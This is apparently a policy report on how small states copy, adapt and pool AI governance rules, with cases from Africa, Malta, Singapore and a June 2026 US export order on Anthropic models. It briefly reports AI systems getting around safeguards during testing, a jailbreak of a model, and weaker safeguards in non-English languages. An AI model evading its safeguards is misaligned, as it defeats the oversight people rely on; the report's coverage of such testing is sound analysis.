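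The 63 percent is probably too high an estimate of the harm from bad copying. Many unreceptive countries were colonies that European powers had conquered, which damaged much more than their courts, while the receptive group includes colonies where Europeans settled in large numbers. A legal system also matters more than one policy document, which officials can ignore if it doesn't fit.

The explanation behind the number applies to AI more directly than the number itself. A judge who applies a foreign rule needs to understand the values behind it, and people take disputes to court only if the rules make sense to them. In the nineteenth century, Colombia adopted Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. It dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, then brought it back from Chilean law decades later, when most other countries had relaxed it. Japan first based its draft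 codes on French law, switched mainly to a German model after extensive comparison, and left room for local custom.

Berkowitz and colleagues count an informed choice between models as adaptation, even if the text changes little. A small ministry can do this. If two officials spend a few weeks comparing three foreign approaches and write down why they prefer one, their approach is closer to Japan's than to Colombia's. Familiarity also helps some small states more than others. Malta's officials and courts already work with EU law, so EU rules on AI are more familiar to them than they would be to Fiji's.

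### The form of an institution without its work

Pritchett and colleagues describe how a government can copy the appearance of a successful institution without copying what made it successful. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", after DiMaggio and Powell's work on why organisations come to look alike. One of their examples is the Solomon Islands, a small state where an international mission helped to restore security after violence in the early 2000s. The mission's showpieces were a modern jail and courthouse that cost millions of dollars. In the first year, the courthouse was used twice and the jail held a handful of inmates, while 800 cases waited and magistrates seldom visited.

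Donors graded how Mozambique, which isn't a small state, manages public money. Measures of laws and procedures averaged a B, and measures of actual practice averaged a C. Ministry officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

Pritchett and colleagues explain why this can go on for decades. An organisation can win support through its results or by resembling institutions admired elsewhere. If donors reward the resemblance, managers have little reason to take risks to improve results. The copied organisation may also receive too much work too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". It then fails in public and loses the trust it needed to improve.

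This could happen quickly with AI. In an invented example, a small state copies a rule that its regulator must test every high-risk AI system for fairness each year. The country uses 20 such systems, and each test takes one employee 30 working days, so the tests take 600 days a year. The regulator's three employees work about 660 days a year between them, which leaves 60 days for complaints, inspections, advice to ministries and their own training. One long illness would put the regulator in breach of the law.

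A government may publish a strategy before it can afford to carry it out and implement it later, so the lack of a budget is stronger evidence of mimicry seven years after publication than one year after.

### What governments have carried out

Onunwa and Shehu, who work for a content and research studio, reviewed AI policy in Africa up to October 2025. They scored countries on twelve criteria, including budgets, legal frameworks, monitoring and foreign partnerships, for a total of up to 24 points. They give the number of countries as twenty but profile 24. They don't publish the score for each criterion, though the profiles allow a rough count:

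- Five governments had committed public money specifically to AI: Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa and Zambia. Senegal and Benin had estimated what their plans would cost.
- Egypt, Benin and Lesotho had a monitoring framework with indicators or timelines, though Lesotho's was part of a draft.
- No government had a binding law on AI in general.

Seven of the 24 are small states.

| Small state | Score (of 24) | Stage in October 2025 | Money for AI |
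|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 19 | Strategy from 2018, new one in preparation | 25 million rupees and a tax deduction |
| Lesotho | 16 | Second draft | A share of the general technology budget |
| Mauritania | 14 | Draft | None published |
| Namibia | 11 | Readiness report | None |
| Gabon | 8 | Readiness assessment | None of its own |
| Republic of Congo | 6 | Seeking a firm to write the strategy | None earmarked |
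| Botswana | 3 | Readiness assessment | None found |

The small states average 11 points and the other 17 countries about 15. But the small states range from 3 to 19, so size explains only part of the difference.

The scores need some caution. Tanzania's profile gives its total as 10 in one place and 13 in another, and several links carry the tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. A quarter of the criteria concern regional and international ties and foreign investment. Lesotho has 16 points, as many as Rwanda, although it had only a draft and almost nothing under way. Its strengths included sending young people to a summit and joining ministerial round tables. The index therefore gives points for some of the appearances that Pritchett and colleagues warn about.

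The same gap appears in richer countries. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* covers eleven states, of which Bahrain, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman and Qatar are small. Ethical concepts appear widely in the eleven states' strategies, but their preparedness scores average below the world standard. The less prepared economies also had more ambitious strategies. Their ambition may be sincere, since a government with poor infrastructure has good reason to write more about infrastructure. The ethical language is more worrying, because the study found little legislation or institutional capacity to back it up. Money alone hasn't closed the gap, since the study places some of the best-equipped countries in a group of "High-Tech Hubs" that lack ethical governance.

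Plantinga and colleagues suggest that governments often treat AI as so exceptional that they overlook rules they already have. The researchers reviewed the laws and policies of twelve African countries and found bank procedures for managing statistical models, and electronic transaction laws that cover accountability and human oversight. A government that adds a copied foreign AI framework to these rules may create two bodies with the same job and depend more on consultants to explain the new framework. For a small state, the duplication may cost more than the copying saves.

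Few African strategies have led to law. The European Commission's 2018 strategy began a process that ended in the AI Act. Yilma and Wodajo (2025, *Strategy as Governance*) looked for the same progression in Africa and found only Ethiopia and Morocco preparing AI bills, and Morocco had no AI strategy.

Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million people, has a draft law that largely follows the EU's approach, sorting AI systems by risk and banning some of them. The regulator would be the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also develops and markets AI products. It would therefore supervise its own competitors, a conflict of interest that the EU's risk categories can't resolve.

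Yilma and Wodajo also point out a problem with the African Union's advice to consider Canadian and British AI rules along with the EU's. Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation, so a drafter who followed this advice could have copied a law that no country had tried.

Some small European states have the same trouble. Faveri and Bhasin count Lithuania, with just under three million people, among the countries that have published a national AI strategy. Yet the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *Management of artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2025) reports that the state has no strategy or common objectives for using AI in its administration. The audit covered only the public sector, but most national strategies promise AI in public services.

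EUROSAI's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI*, a wider audit from the European organisation of national audit offices, suggests what was missing. It compares 12 countries, using more than 92 questions. Seven of the countries are small (Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Slovakia and Switzerland). EUROSAI found that progress speeds up where strategy, money, data, skills and controls advance together, and stalls where they advance separately. A ministry can copy only the strategy from this list. The audit can't prove that coordination caused the progress, because well-run governments probably do all of these things at once anyway.

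### Small island states

Island states are the hardest case. Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, argues in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that global AI rules assume capacities most countries lack. Data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical employees, while Europe's have hundreds. A government that wants a digital identity system may find only two credible suppliers, and its contract is too small for either to care much about losing.

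The usual advice to keep several suppliers therefore doesn't help. These governments also can't always wait for better rules. The Maldives has 1,190 islands and can't run a public office on each, so it depends on digital services. If the choice is between a foreign company's cyclone model whose workings are secret and no early warning, Shareef expects a minister to take the model and give up transparency.

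He describes three conflicting aims: citizens who can contest automated decisions, a state free of control by a foreign supplier, and officials who can inspect and change the software. His claim that no country can have all three at once is too strong as a general rule, since a rich state could run open software on its own machines, but it is plausible for a state with three regulators, expensive diesel power and a small budget. He imagines a tender for an identity system that serves everybody, creates no means of surveillance, allows full inspection and costs less than half a million dollars. He says no supplier could deliver it.

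Shareef's remedy is also a kind of copying. He proposes five requirements, such as a human reviewer who can overturn automated decisions and advance notice when a supplier changes its model. Two come with open-source code, so a small regulator can start from something that already works, and the code does the same job in Malé as in Geneva. But suppliers must also be willing to accept each requirement, and Shareef concedes that the contracts are often too small to give regulators much leverage. He wants island states to pool their technical staff and bargain together. He is promoting his own framework and gives no example of a country that has adopted it.

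### Two island strategies: Mauritius and Malta

Mauritius performs best among the small states in Onunwa and Shehu's review. Its 2018 strategy was Africa's first and came before the agencies' templates, but its policy tools are familiar: an advisory council, a tax break for AI investment and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Plantinga and colleagues think African interest in sandboxes may come partly from their earlier use in financial technology.

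The government adapted these tools by choosing where to use them. Its plans focus on finance, tourism, agriculture and higher education, which suits the country's economy better than a general promise to lead in AI. It has issued guidelines on AI for universities. In 2021 it also adopted narrow rules for automated investment advice, which an existing financial regulator can enforce without a new AI authority. Plantinga and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment to existing rules.

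Implementation has been slow. The strategy proposed a Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council in 2018, but in 2025 the government was still setting up an AI unit inside the technology ministry. The 2025–2026 budget allocated 25 million rupees, roughly half a million US dollars, to AI in the public sector, and start-ups and small firms can deduct up to 150,000 rupees for AI investments. The public-sector allocation is about the price of the single identity system that Shareef thinks nobody could supply for that amount. Onunwa and Shehu found no detailed system for monitoring results. Seven years after the first strategy, Mauritius had some working rules, a little money and the beginnings of an AI unit. It did better than it would have by pure imitation, but nobody can say what the strategy itself achieved.

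Malta has less than half as many people and a more conventional plan. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, its strategy has three pillars: investment and start-ups, AI in the public sector, and AI in private companies. Skills, law and ethics, and infrastructure support all three. Almost any government could have written that list, but the priority sectors are more specific to Malta. They include tourism, customer care and utilities as well as health, education and transport.

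Malta's plan is easier to check than Mauritius's because it has 72 action points that the government uses to monitor progress. The central budget is about 2.5 million euros a year, which is a little over four euros per resident, or about 35,000 euros per action point. Individual projects have other funding, so total spending is higher. But someone must write, supervise and report on each action, which takes nearly as much effort in Malta as in Germany. A small state that borrows the structure of a large country's strategy should probably include far fewer actions.

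### Copied omissions and advanced AI

Drafters who copy a strategy also copy its omissions, which are harder to challenge than a bad paragraph because there is no text to dispute. An omission may have made sense in the original country because a defence plan or another law covered the subject, but the copying country may have neither.

Advanced AI is probably the most serious example. Its risks include powerful help for hackers and systems that people can no longer control. Nobody appears to have counted how many national strategies address these risks. Their dates suggest that few do, because most were published in 2022 or earlier, before most governments had paid much attention to general-purpose models. A small state that copies one of these older strategies in 2026 will also copy the concerns of 2019, such as biased software and a shortage of data scientists, which are still real problems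 but no longer the only ones.

Recent strategies can have the same gap. Kenya, which has one of Africa's largest AI budgets, launched its strategy in March 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance found that the strategy mentions international engagement but doesn't define a role for Kenya in technical safety research or in setting norms for advanced AI. The centre would have liked Kenya to call for an African AI safety and security institute. Smaller neighbours that follow Kenya's text will leave these out too.

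A government can take a position on advanced AI without being able to test a model. It could reasonably reply that it has nothing to add, since Shareef himself says a very small island country could never check one of the most capable models without outside help. But it can still state who in government receives a warning about a dangerous system, which essential services must keep running if a foreign model fails or disappears, and whose test results the country will accept before it buys.

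Without such a position, each ministry settles these questions by itself, usually in a purchase contract that the supplier drafted. If a benefits office relies on a foreign model to assess claims and the company replaces it with a new version, some families may lose their payments although no official has changed a rule. Shareef's requirements would oblige the company to announce the change and test it for fairness beforehand, but only if the contract included them. A government that hasn't decided what it wants also has little to propose in regional or international negotiations.

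The omission matters less for Malta than for Mauritius. The EU AI Act places obligations on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, so Malta can leave much of the problem to the EU. Mauritius has no comparable law. Two pages on advanced AI in its next strategy would probably do more for the country than a longer chapter on skills.

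## Influence through shared rules

Copying can also give a small state some leverage over the companies that build advanced AI. A developer that would ignore a rule in one small country has more reason to follow it if ten countries share it.

### When a developer would comply

Suppose a small state requires developers to test their models for hacking skills before selling them there. A developer has to design and run the test once per rule, at a cost *F*, and deal with local paperwork in every country, at a cost *d*. If each country brings in a profit *v* and *n* similar countries share the rule, complying pays when

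*n* × *v* > *F* + *n* × *d*

or, dividing by *n*, when *v* > *F* / *n* + *d*. Each country must be worth more than its own paperwork plus its share of the test.

In an invented example, each country is worth 3 million dollars a year to the developer, the test costs 8 million a year and the paperwork costs 0.5 million.

| Countries with the same rule | Profit before compliance (millions) | Cost of complying (millions) | Developer's choice |
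|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.5 | Leaves |
| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | Leaves |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | Complies |
| 10 | 30 | 13 | Complies |

If ten countries each have a different rule, they are all in the top row. The developer would have to spend 85 million dollars to keep 30 million, so it leaves all ten. If the ten share a rule, it spends 13 million to keep the same 30 million, so it stays.

The group is fragile because any member might drop the rule to attract AI companies. If seven of the ten do so, the developer leaves the other three.

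A small state can do better still by copying a rule that the developer already follows elsewhere. If the EU requires the same test, the developer has already paid for it, so the small state's market only has to be worth more than the cost of the paperwork. In the example, one country is then enough to make compliance worthwhile. But the state has had no say in what the test covers. Small states therefore have most to gain from writing a common rule where the large markets' rules leave something out, such as testing in the small states' own languages.

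### Where the arithmetic fails

The pooled market may still be too small. If each country's market is worth $0.3 million and the paperwork for each country costs $0.1 million, it takes 41 countries to make the same test worthwhile. If the paperwork costs more than each market is worth, adding members never makes the test worthwhile.

The developer could also sell its model and ignore the rule. With ten members, complying costs 1.3 million dollars per country. If a regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed 13 million for ignoring the rule to cost more than complying, which is over four times what the country is worth to the developer. A shared inspectorate that caught half of all breaches would need a fine of just over 2.6 million.

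A developer may also withhold its newest model and keep selling an older one that the rule doesn't cover. If the older model earns 2 of the 3 million dollars in each country, the developer gives up only 10 million across the ten countries, which is less than the 13 million that complying costs.

Losing a model can hurt the small state more than the developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to the most capable models is becoming part of national cyber defence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, and companies and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. The case shows how fast access can end,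 but it isn't an example of a developer refusing a small state's rule, because the order came from the US government.

There may be no such refusal to study yet, since hardly any government has set a rule that a developer would refuse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including Singapore and Switzerland but also much larger countries such as India and Brazil. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally obliged developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the government bodies set up to evaluate models could act on what they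 found.

Population is also a poor guide to how much a market is worth. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that Singapore, with about six million people, uses Claude nearly six times as much as its population would predict. Usage doesn't measure profit, but a few rich small states might pass the test by themselves while a group of poor ones doesn't.

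### Bradford's conditions

The EU can sometimes change products worldwide by regulating its own market. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called it the only jurisdiction that could do this alone in many areas of law. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet to have this effect.

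| Condition | A small state alone | Several small states with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| A large and fairly uniform consumer market | No | Larger, but with different languages, incomes and laws |
| Regulatory capacity | Rarely; Singapore is an exception | They can share specialists |
| Political will to make strict rules | Possible | Harder, because all of them have to agree |
| Targets that can't move away | Partly: consumers stay, but data centres and start-ups can leave | The same |
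| A product that companies can't cheaply vary by market | Depends on the product | The same |

Small states always lack a big market and usually lack regulatory capacity. *Even Giants* (2022) defines regulatory capacity as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules, and argues that without it a big market gives a jurisdiction no power over international rules. Pooling can therefore fail even when the combined market is big enough. Ten island states whose data protection authorities each have one to five technical employees, the range Shareef gives, would have 10 to 50 in total, and those people already have other work.

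Experts disagree about whether AI products meet the last condition. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published before the EU adopted its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread in both ways, especially through large American companies with "high-risk" products. Schwab and colleagues describe a more sceptical argument from 2026, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it. Data protection was different because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored the data. They also cite the opposing argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so signatories will use them everywhere.

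A small state is at a disadvantage when a product is hard to vary between markets. If a rule requires changes to the model itself, a developer that wants to sell in the EU may well change it worldwide. It won't do that for Malta's market alone, or for Fiji's, and will probably leave that market instead. If the rule only requires changes to documents, the developer can easily comply in Fiji, but users elsewhere gain nothing. A small state's rule is therefore most likely to work when it has little effect beyond its borders.

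A small state can still take part in the *de jure* effect by copying EU laws. Bradford thinks these laws are easy to copy because they are detailed and exist in many languages, and that governments with fewer skilled officials can in effect outsource their regulation to Brussels. Copying these laws may well protect their citizens, but the influence runs from Brussels to them.

### What small states have done together

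The Forum of Small States added a digital branch, Digital FOSS, in October 2022. Since 2023, officials from more than 25 countries have attended its one-week courses on subjects such as cross-border data flows, according to IMDA. Its main product on AI is the AI governance playbook. Singapore and Rwanda announced the playbook in May 2024 and said it would cover the secure design, development and evaluation of AI systems, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*.

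The playbook that appeared that September is broader and less prescriptive. Only one of its four chapters is about trust and regulation, and it suggests starting with existing laws. The others cover skills, computing power, adoption and partnerships, mostly through national examples such as Danish language data and Rwandan health chatbots. Besides the two lead countries, 24 of the forum's 108 member governments contributed. The playbook contains no common rule for developers, so in terms of the model, the small states have shared their experience but have not combined their markets.

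Small states are strongest in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and forum members have a majority. Costa Rica, with about five million people, was one of two countries that led the negotiations on the 2025 resolution to create an international scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Another 72 countries did not vote. The votes against came from the United States and Paraguay, a small state, so the forum doesn't vote as a bloc.

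The vote achieved something by creating a panel that the most powerful AI country opposed, but the panel can only advise. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told a Security Council meeting in September that governments needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. At the same meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards to measure what models can do. His support is welcome, but it doesn't commit his company to anything until those standards exist.

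The leaders of two other small states, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, began the most direct appeal so far with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026. They warned that AI systems had got around safeguards during testing. The launch included 22 leaders from 20 countries, among them Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders want mandatory safety tests, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Singapore joined them, although it did not itself require developers to evaluate models, according to Schwab and colleagues' data, which run to July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the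 appeals at the UN but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

Regional groups could bring small states into larger markets. Singapore wants to align AI governance across the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) when it chairs the group, according to Goh's *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (2026). ASEAN has more than 600 million people, most of them in countries too large to count as small states. But CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN has no common position on the AI organisation proposed by China or on the American-led coalition Pax Silica. Since ASEAN's members haven't agreed which partners to work with, they will probably find it hard to agree on a binding rule for their companies.

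### Singapore's tests

Singapore has put more into shared testing than any other small state. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, open-source software that combines technical tests of an AI system with checks on how its owner manages it. In 2024 it added Project Moonshot, a similar toolkit for generative AI.

In October 2023 Singapore and NIST, the US standards agency, published a mapping between their voluntary frameworks, AI Verify and the AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping matches each item in one with its counterpart in the other, so a company that has recorded who is responsible for a system under AI Verify can see which NIST item this covers. This makes it cheaper for companies to use both.

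The mapping did not change NIST's framework. Singapore had made its own tool easier to use alongside the American one, which is sensible for a small exporter but is more adaptation than influence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government did call for changes to the framework, but these came out of American politics and would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

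In 2024 several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. Singapore joined the American and British institutes in a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. It then led a larger exercise, published in June 2025, in which the institutes tested a model from the French company Mistral and one from Google in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

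Singapore influenced other governments, whose institutes ran tests it had organised and spent time on languages that large developers may neglect. There seems to be no public evidence that Meta, Mistral or Google changed a model because of the results. The institutes didn't need the developers' consent because anyone can download and run these models, so the exercises provide little evidence of whether a small state can get access to a model that its developer keeps private.

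The United States seems to have had more effect on the network's vocabulary. It renamed its institute in June 2025, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation". The network later dropped "safety" too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Singapore's meetings and agreements

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including American and Chinese researchers and staff from leading developers. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies work that rivals could share because all would benefit. Getting Chinese and American experts to agree on a list was an achievement at a time when their governments agreed on little.

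The participants committed no money, though, and the priorities resemble what safety researchers were already working on. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer or government started or expanded a project because of the document. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean university, cites the consensus and AI Verify as signs that Singapore sets norms, but doesn't identify anyone who followed those norms.

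Agreements with companies involve developers more directly. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to work on ways to test advanced models. In October, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry that covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models, so a small state did secure a commitment from a developer.

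The value of Singapore's agreement with Anthropic is hard to judge. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, noted that the company gave no investment figure or headcount. Koh reported that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models and can apply to a programme open to any organisation. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a 30-billion-dollar funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the country's government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. Few small states could offer as much, so even if Singapore's testing expertise helped win the agreement, others can't expect the same result from copying AI Verify.

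After a Singaporean minister asked AI developers to promptly share information about AI-related cyber incidents, OpenAI said it backed the call. Anthropic said it would share the information as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company.

### Is convening influence?

A host chooses the guests and often the first draft, but large powers may attend mainly because nothing they sign will bind them. On this view, Singapore gains visibility and goodwill, and American and Chinese developers go on as before. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that countries without leading developers can constrain those developers through their own laws or international agreements. He would rather these countries govern how people use the models.

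Voluntary terms sometimes end up in binding rules. IMDA's playbook describes how Slovakia, with about five and a half million people, presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and over the working group that updated them in 2024. The EU AI Act now defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does. So the law that developers have most reason to obey includes a definition from a forum that a small state helped to run. It is unclear whether the definition would have been different with another country in the chair.

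Singapore's influence is clearer in Southeast Asia. Its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) has four parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) has the same four parts, with the same headings. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, therefore shares a vocabulary that began in a country of six million. The guide is voluntary and covers little about advanced AI, but it is much better evidence of influence than a list of conferences.

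Shared tests could also help without identical rules. If ten regulators accept the result of one evaluation, the developer pays for it once, even if each regulator responds to the result differently. Singapore seems to be aiming for this. Its minister of state Tan Kiat How wanted countries to agree on evaluations, on when extra safeguards should apply and on incident reports, but he said the point wasn't to make them all regulate in the same way (quoted by Lee, 2026, in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

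Existing networks may matter most after an accident. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study which concludes that serious coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If so, Singapore's exercises could seem useless for years and then supply a test that other governments quickly adopt. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also prefer many overlapping forums to one central body, partly because others can carry on when one fails. This leaves room for small states to host forums, though Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation to be among like-minded allies. The crisis argument is hard to disprove, since the organisers of any meeting without results can say they are preparing for a crisis.

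Evidence about what developers did would settle more than further arguments. Researchers could test the influence of the multilingual exercise fairly cheaply by comparing how later versions of the same models behave in the languages the institutes tested and in similar languages they did not. If, for example, the share of unsafe answers fell from 20 to 12 percent in the tested languages and from 20 to 17 percent in the others, general progress would explain 3 points of the 8-point drop, and the exercise could explain the other 5. The two groups of languages would need similar numbers of speakers and similar amounts of training text, since developers may be improving performance in the larger languages anyway.

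A dated record of what Singapore's testers reported before a release, and what the company then changed, would be useful evidence of influence through the agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft. For the mapping with NIST, useful evidence would be a revision of the American framework that uses AI Verify's wording, or an official's account of why the framework changed. A case where a developer delayed or altered a model for a group of small states, against its own commercial interest, would be stronger evidence than any of these.

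## Influence through a different course

A small state can also seek influence outside common rules by offering something other countries can't. It might make a part that every AI company needs, stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, pass the first law of its kind, or attract data centres with cheap power and few rules. A US government order of June 2026 is a hard test for all of these approaches.

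### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic received the US government's order barring foreigners from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the afternoon of 12 June, and disabled both models for everyone that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees.

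The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, though it had an interest in playing the problem down. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

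*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the government could hardly keep up the restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. This is less reassuring for a small state than it seems, because the comparable model that Anthropic named was also American, and the same department could have restricted it with a similar letter.

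The order made no exception for allies. It covered citizens of Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch; of the Netherlands, home to a company that chipmakers can't do without; and of the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to host a large American data centre. Two days later the European Commission, which speaks for a market of about 450 million people, warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

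American customers lost the models too, which probably helped end the restriction. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreigners would have lost access, and the pressure to restore it would have been weaker.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that Europeans overreacted. On this view, American officials responded hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool they had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies would choose something less harmful to its own companies. Reiners may well be right about the motive. But Reiners also reports that when the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get even an informal promise.

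### Specialising in one part of the supply chain

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes four "pathways" for middle powers. Its researchers studied policy documents from a range of countries and the EU, and interviewed people who build AI in some of them. Singapore is the only country in their comparison with clearly fewer than ten million people, though Israel is close to that number. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from the costs Chatham House describes.

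| Pathway | What the government does | Example | Prospects for a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Good only where it already has a strong industry |
| Align | Commits to the US or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Open, but most have less to trade |
| Share | Pools money, computing power and rules | European Union | Best inside an existing bloc |
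| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | Japan, Singapore | Hard without many skilled staff |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. Both companies have strong positions because customers would need years to replace them, though neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is a small state. In an invented example, two small states each supply American AI companies with something worth 50 million dollars a month. The first makes a component that would take 24 months to replace, so losing it would cost 1.2 billion dollars. The second hosts computing that could move abroad in three months, so losing it would cost 150 million dollars, which gives the second state an eighth of the first's leverage.

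The Dutch position has produced a modest result. France dropped its objections to Pax Silica after informal assurances that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU protected its own bottleneck but got no promise about access to models. France's power to hold up EU membership may have mattered as much as the machines. A bottleneck also attracts pressure. American rules already cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, and a country of one million people would have to resist such rules without France's help.

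Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two areas, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trade their speciality for long-term access to advanced models. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a warning. The advice is harder for a small state to follow because it has to guess which components will matter in the 2030s, and one wrong guess could use up most of its budget, while a large country can back several candidates.

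Some small states already have a suitable speciality. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that advanced AI will still need people to test new medicines and build the plants that make them. Denmark and Switzerland, which have large drug companies and fewer than ten million people each, could offer clinical trials and production in exchange for access. But a contract with a developer wouldn't have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. A guarantee of access would have to come from the US government, which refused to give one to the whole EU.

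### Keeping ties to both powers

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the most developed case for not choosing a side. It studies "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China but can't impose rules on others. The three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, of which only Singapore is small.

Even developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so regulators rely on certificates, audits and disclosure. The two powers can't easily check each other's systems or promises. The argument is that a trusted third country could do some of this checking and gain influence over the rules, and that it also gains by delaying its final choice, since nobody knows which technology or rules will win.

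- South Korea delays. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its security. After Washington restricted chip equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. By mid-2025 American officials were talking of revoking them.
- Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects. Its strengths are in software, data and standards, so it can change partners more cheaply than a country with chip factories.
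- India tries to change what the discussion is about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the emphasis from caution and security towards development, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

Tran compares the three cases and traces how events unfolded in each. The paper uses terms from network theory but doesn't measure any country's position in a network, and Tran describes it as an initial exploration rather than a full causal theory. It can show that these strategies exist and how they might work, but not that ambiguity produced the results, because it has no case of a country that hedged and got nothing. South Korea also makes over 60 percent of the world's memory chips, by the projection Tran cites, so it may have won its waivers through specialisation rather than ambiguity.

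Tran gives no example for the boldest part of the argument, in which Washington or Beijing relies on a swing state's certificate for the other's AI. Singapore's joint testing exercises show that a small state can organise the work, but not that either power would accept the results.

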